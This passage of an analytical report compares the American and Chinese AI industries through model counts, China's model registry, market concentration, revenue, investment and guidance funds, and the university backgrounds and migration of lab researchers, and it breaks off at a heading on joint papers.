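Both lists probably miss some models. American labs often keep their training compute secret, and Our World in Data warns that the large-scale list may leave out models with undisclosed details. The notable list may undercount Chinese models because Epoch AI can take months to add less prominent releases. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 40 American and 15 Chinese notable models for 2024. The 2026 edition counted 50 and 30 for 2025, and reported that both numbers were down from 2024. If both editions are right, Epoch AI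 must have raised its 2024 counts above 50 and 30 between the two editions, at least doubling the Chinese count. Stanford HAI took the 2025 counts from a snapshot of 12 February 2026, so they may rise in the same way.

An even stricter measure counts only models that score near the top. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the United States still makes more top-tier models, although the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026. The count depends heavily on the cut-off and the benchmark. With a cut-off ten points below the leader, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would have passed easily on the old version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index but narrowly failed on the new one.

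### What China's registry counts

The largest count of Chinese AI comes from the government's model registry. Qian used two sets of filings, updated to November 2025. One covers generative AI services and shows who offers them and where. The other covers the algorithms behind generated text, images, video and sound, and Qian used it to see what the leading developers were working on.

Private companies have dominated the filings since 2023. They include AI specialists, other companies such as the education group TAL, and a few foreign firms such as Tesla. State-owned companies have filed far fewer models. China Mobile had filed three, China Telecom five and the computing group Inspur seven. Universities and government bodies mostly filed specialised tools. For instance, Tongji University's civil engineers built CivilGPT for their own field, and an information centre in Guangxi built a model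 for legal cooperation with South-East Asia.

The filings are also concentrated geographically. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for more than 80% of development and deployment, and the top three for more than 60%. These places have much of the country's talent, and their local governments can afford to pay companies for filing. This concentration is consistent with the dominance of many private companies, because a large number of firms can be based in a few places.

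Filings surged after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Filings for new uses of existing models peaked about three months later, and those for newly developed models about six months later. Reviews take two to three months for a new use and two to five for a new model, so many companies must have acted soon after R1 came out. Qian links the surge to companies rushing to use DeepSeek's models and to rivals rushing to release their own. Some of the apparent variety in the registry therefore comes from different services running on one developer's models.

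The total of more than 6,000 filings is a poor guide to the number of competitive labs for other reasons too. It includes companies that only fine-tuned an open model or connected their app to another company's model. The registry also has one entry per model family, regardless of the number of versions, so Qwen and CivilGPT count equally, although only Qwen competes near the frontier. Epoch AI's data counts releases separately, so the same lab can appear many times, as Alibaba does with 11 entries in 2025.

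The registry also omits internal tools, military research and overseas operations, because companies have to file only services offered to the public in China. Its dates run about three months behind the actual work. The registry is good evidence that AI services in China are widespread and mostly private, but it cannot show how many developers could replace DeepSeek or Alibaba if either dropped out.

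### Usage and revenue

China's position looks strongest on OpenRouter. Chinese models had about 66% of the traffic in Akimitsu's July snapshot, and American models had 33%. Fortune reported that Chinese companies had six of the ten most-used models at one point that month. The Chinese side's own concentration index could be at most about 2,640, the equivalent of almost four equal developers, and only if Chinese developers accounted for all of the worldwide index of 1,149. The same calculation gives no useful limit on American concentration because the American share is so much smaller.

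OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who want to switch easily between models, so its rankings are weak evidence of what consumers use. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* (张, 2026) cites estimates that ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, Alibaba's Qwen 170 million and DeepSeek 130 million. Doubao has more users than the other two combined, although some people use more than one app. Chinese consumer AI seems to be more concentrated than the OpenRouter rankings suggest.

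A snapshot from one marketplace also misses most of the ways companies use AI. Chinese models processed about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to an official figure reported by BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. That total includes the Chinese companies' own apps and cloud services.

An open-weight model can be widely used without earning its developer much, because other companies can run it and keep the payments. Z.ai put GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter and published its weights on 26 August 2026. Within a day, 12 competitors were offering the model, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Total use of the model rose by 17%, but Z.ai's share of it fell from 88% to 22%, 张 reports. A ranking by model would have shown Z.ai gaining, even though its own traffic on the platform fell by 70%.

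Epoch AI estimated in October that six leading Chinese firms together earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Annualised revenue, which projects recent monthly revenue over a full year, was about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. It was $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, about $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax.

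These figures give an index of about 5,280 for the two American companies and 2,280 for the six Chinese ones, a much bigger difference than in the release counts. Some of the difference is due to the choice of companies. The American figure leaves out Google. If Google earned as much from its models as OpenAI, the American index would fall to about 3,530, still well above the Chinese one. The estimates for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to models. Including the money that AI brings in through their other businesses would raise their totals and could raise the Chinese index.

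Other uncertainties in the Chinese figures matter less. The research firm Rhodium Group put DeepSeek's annualised revenue at $500 million, half the estimate above, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). Using the lower figure barely changes the index, because DeepSeek is small compared with ByteDance and Alibaba either way.

The table puts the measures side by side. "Index" means the HHI among that country's own developers.

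| Measure | American total | Chinese total | American index | Chinese index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale models released in 2025 | 68 | 79 | Not available | Not available |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | 2,230 | 1,720 |
| OpenRouter traffic, July 2026 | 33% | 66% | Not available | At most about 2,640 |
| Annualised revenue, 2026 | $105 billion (two companies) | $11 billion (six companies) | 5,280 | 2,280 |

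China leads on the easiest measures to meet, which are training a fairly large model and attracting developers who can switch at any time. The United States leads where a model has to stand out or customers have to pay a lot for it. Where a concentration index is available for both countries, the American industry is more concentrated, though the size of the gap varies widely. China has the equivalent of roughly four to six equal-sized labs, and the United States two to five. This contrast is smaller than the usual comparison of three American labs with dozens of Chinese ones suggests, because most of the Chinese labs have small shares.

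### Consolidation and new entry in 2026

China's industry may be moving towards fewer developers. In June 2026 Alex Yao, JPMorgan's head of research on Chinese shares, said the "hundred-model war" was giving way to a small group of globally competitive companies, Digital Today reported. 01.AI, one of the earlier "six little dragons", shifted its focus in early 2025 to helping companies use AI in their work, mainly with DeepSeek's models, according to Qian.

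Leading developers also filed fewer new models in 2025, which Qian interprets as a sign that the industry is probably consolidating. The evidence is weak, because a company that improves its existing models instead of starting a new family stops appearing in new filings even though it is still in the market.

Investment is a better sign of concentration. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot and similar labs raised about 9 billion yuan privately in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised 179 billion yuan (roughly $27 billion) from private investors and stock-market listings, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Equity investment in the whole Chinese AI sector in 2026 had reached 282 billion yuan by 21 August. If the two 2026 figures cover the same kinds of deals, these few labs took almost two thirds of the money.

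But newcomers kept arriving from other industries, including Xiaomi, Meituan and miHoYo, the three companies Osawa described. At least one barrier to entry is now lower. The analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune that when the American chip controls began, nobody could have imagined Meituan training a model as large as LongCat-2.0 on Chinese processors.

Positions among the established labs are not settled either. Z.ai's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, according to 凤凰网, and MiniMax's also grew several times over. An index for a single month cannot show such changes, so a market that has had the same leader for years can have the same score as one where the leader changes every few months.

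The industry can consolidate while new developers enter because the two trends affect different kinds of companies. Investors are putting money into a few specialised labs, while the newcomers are established businesses that can fund AI with income from phones, deliveries or games. The number of Chinese developers could therefore stay high even if most small independent start-ups gave up, as long as the larger businesses kept funding AI.

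## Who pays for the labs

Four groups pay for frontier AI: investors who buy shares in a lab, parent companies with profits from other businesses, customers, and governments. American labs receive far more from investors and customers than Chinese labs do. Chinese labs have more varied backers, including state-run investment funds and cities that compete to attract AI companies. But in 2026 a few Chinese start-ups began to receive most of the new money, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do in the United States.

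### How much money there is

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to the AI Index figures that Lynch reports. The OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) shows a smaller gap, mainly because its American figure is lower. It counts only venture capital, which investors put into young companies in exchange for shares, and reports $194 billion for American AI firms and $13.9 billion for Chinese ones.

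Foreign investors supplied part of the money that American AI firms received. American venture investors put $124 billion into AI firms worldwide, $70 billion less than American firms received. Chinese investors put in $17.2 billion, more than Chinese firms received.

The American lead in venture investment was still very large in 2026. *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026) cites first-quarter venture investment across all industries of $267 billion in the United States and $20 billion in China. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) puts American venture deals for the first nine months at $515.8 billion. AI companies received 82.7% of that, or about $427 billion. In China, 凤凰网 reported 282 billion yuan for AI up to 21 August, or about $42 billion.

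| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| AI venture capital, 2025 | $194 billion | $13.9 billion | 14 |
| Venture capital in all industries, first quarter of 2026 | $267 billion | $20 billion | 13 |
| AI investment in 2026 | About $427 billion (venture capital to September) | About $42 billion (equity to 21 August) | 10 |

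The table shows that the United States has at least ten times as much outside money as China on every measure. The ratio falls from row to row, but each row measures something different, so the fall is poor evidence that China is catching up.

Yap, a finance executive who wants Chinese start-ups to find new sources of funding, also cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that American AI companies raised more than $380 billion between 2023 and 2026 and Chinese ones barely a tenth of that. The ratio fits the last row of the table, but the American total is smaller than Dominguez's figure for nine months of 2026. The consultants must have stopped counting early in 2026 or used a narrower definition of AI.

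All these totals leave out what Google, Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance spend on their own labs, so China can support more labs than its small venture market suggests.

### Where the American money goes

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), three companies agreed to provide $110 billion of it: Amazon $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank $30 billion each. OpenAI will receive $35 billion of Amazon's share only if it goes public or reaches a technological milestone.

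Anthropic raised $30 billion in February. In May it raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). CryptoRank's *These 3 Charts Show How Venture Capital Has Concentrated At The Top* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI ($20 billion) and the self-driving car company Waymo ($16 billion) together raised about $188 billion in the first quarter. That is 70% of the $267 billion that Yap cites for all American venture investment in that quarter.

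OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $237 billion over the first nine months. If Dominguez's total includes their rounds in full, that was 56% of American AI venture capital.

Rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5% of all American venture dollars in the first half of the year (Dina, 2026, *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*). Funding was spread more evenly in the third quarter. Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026) reports that no company raised a sum like OpenAI's, but a record 27 rounds reached $1 billion. In one of them, Safe Superintelligence, an American lab trying to join the frontier, raised $5 billion.

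Anthropic's initial public offering in November raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders, according to Anthropic (2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* describes the public offering as the largest in history, ahead of the $75 billion that xAI's owner, SpaceX, raised in June.

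OpenAI found investors harder to persuade. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Interest fell short, so it cut the target to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that investors sent the first $11 billion on 6 November. The round was still open on 1 December.

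Many of the largest investors also supply the labs. The seven companies in Anthropic's private sale were the chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, the memory maker Micron, an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC, and the cloud providers Google and Microsoft. Some of their money will probably return to them as payment for chips and computing. Suppliers can therefore justify investments that would look too risky to anyone else, but if demand for AI fell, they would lose sales while their shares in the labs lost value.

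### How a guidance fund works

Chinese governments at every level invest in companies too, mainly through government guidance funds. These are state-initiated funds meant to earn returns and to steer capital towards policy priorities. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, identified 1,863 of them. A typical fund works as follows:

1. A national or local government sets up a limited partnership. One of its agencies becomes the general partner, which chooses investments and can veto them.
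2. The government puts in tax revenue and income from land sales. Other partners add money. People in the industry call these partners "social capital", but they are often state-owned companies or state banks.
3. The fund's rules set out which industries it may invest in, at what stage of a company's growth, and where. Many funds have to invest locally or come under pressure to do so.
4. The fund buys shares in companies or puts money into other funds, including private ones, which then choose companies themselves.
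5. If the companies grow, the shares gain value and the government earns a return. If they fail, the government and its partners lose money.

Beraja and colleagues found that 73% of the money was invested indirectly, through other funds. Some of those funds invest in further funds, so the researchers traced the money through up to four layers. This let them link more than 90% of it to companies that make goods or provide services.

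Government guidance funds spread money more widely across the country than private investors do. Private funds are based mainly in rich coastal provinces, and some poorer provinces have almost none. Guidance funds are distributed more like AI companies, with a slight tilt towards poorer provinces. This may help founders who cannot easily move to Beijing or Shanghai because of China's restrictions on internal migration.

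The government funds also back less established companies. At the time of investment, AI companies that attracted private funds had produced about three times as much software as those that attracted government funds. By the end of 2023, the government-backed companies had increased their output by around 500%, a faster rate than the privately backed ones, but they had started from a lower base and their total output was still smaller.

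Beraja and colleagues think government investment also attracts private money. Of the 4,115 AI companies with both kinds of investor, 71% received government money first. Government funds may simply invest earlier, so the order alone is weak evidence. However, private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the company directly than when the money had arrived through another fund. This suggests they treated the government's choice as useful information, perhaps about which companies would suit future policy.

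The evidence is weaker on whether the funds are good value. Officials have wide discretion over large sums, which creates opportunities for corruption. The strong growth of government-backed companies suggests that officials don't mostly waste the money, but the number of programs a company produces is a crude measure of success and a poor guide to whether it can train a frontier model.

### The $912 billion and $184 billion estimates

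Two large figures for guidance funds often appear in comparisons of Chinese and American AI spending. Both come from Beraja and colleagues.

The first is $912 billion and covers every industry. The AI Index describes it as money the funds deployed between 2000 and 2023. The study itself describes it in one place as what the funds invested in the decade up to the second quarter of 2023, and in another as their total capital by that date. These are not the same, because funds can hold capital for years before investing it.

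The second figure, $184 billion, is the amount the funds invested in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, in more than 20,000 transactions with 9,623 companies. The researchers identified AI companies by searching business registrations for keywords that included "big data", "robotics" and "automation" as well as "machine learning", so many of these companies have probably never worked on a language model.

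According to the study, AI received 23% of the funds' investment. But 23% of $912 billion is $210 billion, $26 billion more than the study's figure of $184 billion for AI. Perhaps the percentage applies only to money that the researchers could trace to companies. If they traced about 90% of the $912 billion, 23% of that would be about $189 billion, close to their figure.

Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study, adds to the confusion by saying that the AI share went to 1.4 million companies. In the study, 1.4 million is the number of registered companies that matched the keywords, and fewer than 1% of them received government investment.

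Adding either figure to the $12.4 billion of private investment in 2025 would be wrong, because that total covers one year, while the government figures cover a decade or more and end in 2023. The $912 billion also includes money for industries other than AI. Even the $184 billion might overlap with private totals, because a private fund can invest money it received from a government fund, and a database may record the deal as private.

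Counting the missing government money could make the gap much smaller than the 23-to-1 ratio suggests, but it is very unlikely to close it. If the funds had invested all $184 billion between 2015 and mid-2023, they would have spent about $22 billion a year. Government investment in AI has grown steadily since 2015, so a rough estimate for 2025 might double that amount. If none of it overlapped with private investment, the Chinese total would be about $56 billion, still a fifth of the American one.

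The average investment is also small by the standards of frontier labs. The $184 billion was spread across 9,623 companies, or about $19 million each, over as many as 24 years. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax's research computing alone cost about $141 million in a year. Some companies certainly received far more than the average, but a system that invests in thousands of companies across the country is better suited to creating many small AI businesses than to funding a few frontier labs.

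### Competition between cities

Cities also give companies money without taking shares. Besides the rewards of up to 5 million yuan for filing a model, some local governments offer compute vouchers, which companies can use to rent computing power, according to Qian.

The easiest way to earn a cash reward for filing is to file a cheap model, because the reward depends on paperwork. Vouchers are better targeted at training because they are worth something only to companies that use computing. But they also make computing artificially cheap, so companies may run projects they would not have paid for themselves.

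Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, offers a 50 million yuan reward for a foundation model trained on more than 10 billion tokens, which is a low threshold. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so training a model with 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ calculations. This is less than a thousandth of what Epoch AI requires for its list of large-scale models. Unless Hangzhou sets other conditions, a company could receive many times what it spent on training.

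Competition between cities can waste money even when every company builds a real model. If a start-up moves to another city for a reward of 5 million yuan, the country has no more models than before and 5 million yuan less to spend on something else. Qian raises the possibility of waste and points out that many local governments are already short of money.

Competition between cities also has advantages. A founder rejected by one city can try another, so no single official decides which ideas receive support. Qian considers the system a hybrid of state planning and markets. The central government sets priorities, but competition between cities strongly influences where companies settle and which models they file.

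The total cost of filing rewards is probably modest. Even if cities had paid 5 million yuan for each of about 6,000 filings, they would have spent 30 billion yuan, less than a third of what DeepSeek raised in one round in October 2026. The true figure must be far lower, because many rewards are smaller and some filings earn nothing.

### DeepSeek's change of course

DeepSeek went without outside investors for three years, then raised $7.4 billion in June 2026 at a valuation of more than $50 billion. That was the largest first round by any Chinese start-up, according to *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026).

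Liang Wenfeng reportedly changed his mind in April, when Anthropic previewed Mythos and he concluded that DeepSeek would need far more data and computing to match it. He still kept control. The investors' money went into a partnership that he runs, and they agreed not to sell their shares for five years.

DeepSeek returned to investors within months. In October it raised $15 billion, nearly twice its original target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* puts the round at nearly $16 billion, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* puts it at 105.5 billion yuan, or about $15.7 billion. DeepSeek has not disclosed the amount.

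Company registration records from November show who took part. The new investors share a 17.3% stake in DeepSeek, which Yicai Global valued at 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) after the round. Their stake would therefore be worth about 106 billion yuan, which agrees with the reported amount. This may not be independent confirmation, since the valuation could have been calculated from that amount.

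Tencent's affiliates supplied about 9.6% of the money, as did funds backed by the battery maker CATL. The state-owned telephone company China Mobile and an entity under the investment bank Citic Securities supplied about 7.7% each, and the venture firm Monolith 7.2%. Smaller investors included China Telecom, Meituan, the carmaker Geely, the appliance maker Midea and the phone maker Vivo.

Five investors provided about 42% of DeepSeek's October round, while three companies promised 90% of OpenAI's $122 billion. Tencent provided 9.6% of the DeepSeek round and received about 1.7% of the company, though it also holds shares from June. No outside investor in the October round came close to gaining control, but several have interests that a hedge fund did not. Phone companies, carmakers and appliance makers may want models that suit their products, and state-owned companies may pay more attention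 to government priorities.

Some of DeepSeek's investors also compete with it. Tencent, Meituan and China Telecom all develop their own models, just as Google builds Gemini and owns shares in Anthropic. Because of these links, counting companies overstates the labs' independence. If Tencent ran into financial trouble, for instance, both its Hunyuan models and DeepSeek might lose support.

### Money for a few Chinese leaders

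DeepSeek's fundraising is part of a wider shift of investment towards a group of leading start-ups that also includes Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. Based on totals from 凤凰网 and the AI Index, the group took roughly a tenth of private AI investment in China in 2025 and 63% of equity investment in Chinese AI in the first eight months of 2026. The later figure includes stock-market listings, so the two are not strictly comparable, but listings alone are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

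Measured by the share going to a few start-ups, Chinese funding is no more widely spread than American funding. A handful of start-ups took 63% of the Chinese total, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI took about 56% of American AI venture capital over a similar period.

By August, funding was more evenly divided among the Chinese leaders than among the American three. DeepSeek's June round of about 50 billion yuan made up 28% of the 179 billion yuan the Chinese group had raised, while OpenAI had raised about half of the American total. In the autumn, funding in both countries became more concentrated in a single company. DeepSeek's October round brought its 2026 total to about 155 billion yuan. That was at most 55% of the Chinese group's total, a figure that assumes the other companies had raised nothing since August.

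In the United States, Anthropic's stock-market offering had a similar effect. Including the private sale, the company had raised about $213 billion in 2026 by the end of November. That was 58% of the total raised by the three American labs, or just under half if all of SpaceX's offering counts as money for xAI.

But DeepSeek's competitors are not short of money by their own past standards. Even without DeepSeek's June round, the group had raised about 129 billion yuan ($19 billion) by August. A tenth of that is almost nine times Z.ai's earlier annual budget for research computing. Qian notes that Z.ai and MiniMax are listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so they can sell new shares to the public. DeepSeek may list in Shanghai early in 2027, according to TechNode.

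Small independent developers find it harder to raise money. Yap writes that government-backed funds favour later-stage companies and that venture capital for young companies is only starting to recover from a three-year slump. By contrast, Beraja and colleagues' data, which ended in 2023, showed government funds backing less established companies. If Yap is right, public money that once spread across thousands of companies may now be making the industry more concentrated.

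China also has limited venture capital. Venture funds registered in the first five months of 2026 had 154 billion yuan under management, already more than those registered in all of 2025. DeepSeek's October round equaled more than two thirds of that 154 billion. Many of its backers were industrial companies with their own money, so not all of the round was money that smaller start-ups would otherwise have received. But few Chinese labs could attract such investors, and venture funds alone would have difficulty filling a second round of the same size.

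Revenue from customers cannot yet replace money from investors. DeepSeek raised more in its October round than it would earn in 15 years at the annualised revenue Epoch AI estimated. Anthropic raised about $118 billion from its November share sales, which is less than two years of its revenue. If investors lost interest in AI, Anthropic would have to slow down, but DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors would have much less income to fall back on.

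## What universities contribute to the labs

Labs in both countries get most of their researchers from universities. The clearest difference is that many Chinese doctoral students work on a lab's core models before they graduate, while OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer internships. Other university ties differ less between the two countries. Only one of China's leading AI start-ups came out of a university, and American labs also have founders from academia and hire heavily from it.

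### Founders

Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Z.ai in 2019 (China Daily, 2026), and the university incubated the company (Caixin Global, 2025). One of the founders, Tang Jie, was still chief scientist when Z.ai listed its shares in January 2026. By then the company needed far more money than a university could provide. It lost $329 million in the first half of 2025 on revenue of $27.3 million, and its backers included Alibaba, Tencent and several local government funds.

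Most of China's other well-known AI start-ups have commercial origins. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, StepFun's founders had worked at Microsoft, and Baichuan's founder had run the search company Sogou. 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, came from venture capital. Meituan, Xiaomi and the technology giants built their labs inside existing businesses. University spin-offs are therefore only a small part of why China has so many developers.

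Moonshot, an independent start-up, is one of China's strongest labs, and universities in both China and the United States helped train its founder, Yang Zhilin. Yang graduated from Tsinghua in 2015 and took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he was lead author of widely cited papers, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). He returned to China and started Moonshot in 2023.

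The three leading American labs also have academic roots. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a doctorate from Princeton, and OpenAI's first chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, earned his at the University of Toronto. Google's DeepMind began with researchers who had met at University College London. Z.ai was spun off from a university, but most of its Chinese competitors and all three American labs were not.

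### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

The most detailed evidence on staff concerns DeepSeek. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart (2026) of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, traced the careers of everyone listed as an author on DeepSeek's seven main papers up to V4 in April 2026. They found that 80 of these people had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* (2026) exaggerates when it says the model that made the company famous was the work of a team "entirely educated in China".

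Even so, more than half of the authors with known affiliations had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. That share hardly changed from the first edition, published with Stanford HAI in 2025, although the number of authors grew by 60%.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Authors with only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
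| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

The percentages leave out authors without known affiliations, who now number 85, or 24% of the total, up from 10% a year earlier. The true share would be 41% if none of them had spent their whole careers in China and 65% if all of them had. The higher figure is probably closer, because students who have just started to publish leave few records and most likely come from nearby universities. Affiliations are also an imperfect guide to education, since someone who took a master's degree abroad without publishing there could easily count as trained only in China.

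Foreign experience seems to be more common at the centre of the team. Of the 31 people who signed all seven papers, only 10, about a third, had exclusively Chinese affiliations. The 80 authors with American ties were also the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations, but citations accumulate over time, so this may partly reflect longer careers. The jump in the median for all authors is also weak evidence of their quality, since much of it comes from the attention that DeepSeek's own papers received in 2025.

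For *DeepSeek and AI Innovation* (2025), Allen read the online biographies of DeepSeek's team and found that most members and their advisers had studied in China. Times Higher Education reported in *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025) that the team consisted of current students and recent graduates of leading Chinese universities, including Tsinghua and Peking University.

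It is harder to say whether other labs are similar. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's report on its model, lists contributors alphabetically by first name without their universities, so it does not show which of them were Tsinghua students. Matt White of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, visited nine AI companies in April 2026 and described them in *Eight Days in China* (2026). He writes that most of their labs had both returnees from American or British universities and researchers trained entirely in China, though he did not count either group. According to White, the returnees kept up with foreign research, while the others were especially strong at building and optimising the underlying software.

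The one direct comparison with an American lab comes from the 2025 edition of the DeepSeek study, which also covered the 265 people credited on OpenAI's system card for o1, an early reasoning model. They had 4,403 citations on average but a median of only 338, not far above DeepSeek's 249 at the time. A few very famous researchers raised OpenAI's average, and the typical author at both companies had a fairly short publication record. However, the two lists may cover different kinds of work. A system card deals mainly with a model's testing and safety, so many of its authors may not have helped train the model.

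### Who stays in the United States

Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions train researchers who then leave. Of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China, and most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States returned to China. But the sample included only people who had written a paper for a Chinese company. It therefore excluded Chinese graduates who took jobs at Google and stayed there, so it cannot show what share of American-trained researchers leave.

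A better way to find out is to follow people who start in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang did this with 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were elsewhere. The share who stayed is close to the long-term figure of about 90% for Chinese researchers who come for a doctorate.

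The few who leave can still matter a great deal. Yang was one of the ten who left. Another founded a different start-up, two took senior positions at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. American companies gained many of the 87 who stayed. By 2025, 41 of them worked in industry, more than half at seven of the largest technology companies. Many had moved there from American universities.

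The number of Chinese researchers who never leave China may be changing faster. Chinese institutions employed 11% of the sampled NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. Over the same period, the share of authors who grew up in China, judging by where they took their first degree, rose from 29% to nearly half. Sheehan and Zhuang think more of these researchers are choosing to stay in China from the start, although the 2022 data do not show exactly how many.

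White similarly heard that many top students no longer applied to American universities, and that Chinese graduates of Stanford, Berkeley and MIT no longer assumed they would join an American lab. This does not contradict the 87% figure, because people established in 2019 face different choices from people graduating in 2026. But White's account rests on conversations in China, where a visitor is unlikely to meet graduates who stayed in America.

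Stanford HAI also reports that net migration of leading AI authors and inventors to the United States fell 92%, from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, on a 12-month rolling average. The country had about 220,000 such researchers, more than four times as many as India, which ranked second and had the largest net loss in 2025, at 16.9. The data cover only researchers outside China, so they cannot show how much of the decline was due to Chinese researchers staying at home.

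### Students on the core teams

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in the United States, toured Chinese labs around the end of April 2026 with a group of American and British researchers and writers. He describes the trip in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. He stopped at Alibaba's Beijing campus, then visited Z.ai, Moonshot, Tsinghua, Meituan, Xiaomi and 01.AI within 36 hours. He also met researchers from Ant Group and others.

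Lambert found that students made up a large proportion of the core contributors at every lab. Kevin Xu, who was on the same trip, writes in Interconnected (2026) that the students are mostly doctoral candidates in their mid-twenties from Chinese universities. They are called interns, but their internships last one or even two years, and the labs give them the same access to data and computing as full-time employees. White put the average age of the researchers he met at about 25, and one lab told him it had high-school students on its team.

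Both sides have practical reasons for the arrangement. The labs told Xu that language models were too new and changing too fast for long experience to matter much, so they preferred quick learners with fresh ideas. Doctoral advisers do not have enough computing power at their universities for their students to test ambitious ideas. If they lend the students to a lab, the students can run the experiments and publish the results jointly with the university.

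According to Lambert, OpenAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor offer no internships. Google has interns connected with Gemini, but people worry that the interns will be kept away from the important work. The American institute Ai2 does integrate students into its language-model team, much as the Chinese labs do, but it is a non-profit and its models do not compete with the best from OpenAI or Anthropic.

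Lambert thinks their young staff help explain why Chinese labs are so good at catching up. A finished model combines hundreds of small improvements to data, architecture and training, and a clever idea is useless if it does not fit with the rest. Researchers therefore have to do dull work and accept that some of their ideas will be left out. Lambert found Chinese researchers more willing to do both, and less interested in personal credit. He also found that they were less attached to older methods and had fewer opinions about AI's risks to society.

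His evidence on the American side is thinner. He mentions rumours that internal politics brought down Meta's Llama team, and a story, which he is not sure is true, about labs having to pay a top researcher to stop complaining that an idea had not made it into the final model. He also grants that the Chinese approach may be less suited to opening up new fields. Some of the lab leaders he met wanted a more ambitious research culture, but others doubted that this could happen soon without changes to Chinese education and incentives.

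Lambert was also struck by how respectfully Chinese labs talked about each other. They feared ByteDance as a competitor and admired DeepSeek's research, but he heard none of the hostility he hears in private conversations with American labs. A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs disagreed in a comment on Interconnects, saying that the rivalry was real and that Lambert might have missed it because "people did not want to show it to a visitor". White heard about two teams at the same company who worked on the same problem but refused to share their results because each wanted better numbers at the next internal demonstration.

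The reader's objection is plausible because the visits were short, the labs chose who would speak, and many conversations were off the record, so nobody else can check them. Only about 30% of the group spoke Mandarin. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by another member of the group, warns that the hosts were doing their best to make a good impression and that the visitors met only a few people at each company. A source quoted in the Beijing News called the visit a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas.

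The accounts by Lambert, Xu, White and Lingua Sinica all come from the same tour, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between four separate visits would be. It is still fairly safe to conclude that students do important work at Chinese labs, because a lab would have trouble inventing a large group of student researchers, and Times Higher Education had reported students at DeepSeek more than a year earlier. The number of students is much less certain, and so is whether they care less about personal credit, since a lab can easily arrange for its staff to be modest and polite during a visit.

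### Joint papers and shared staff

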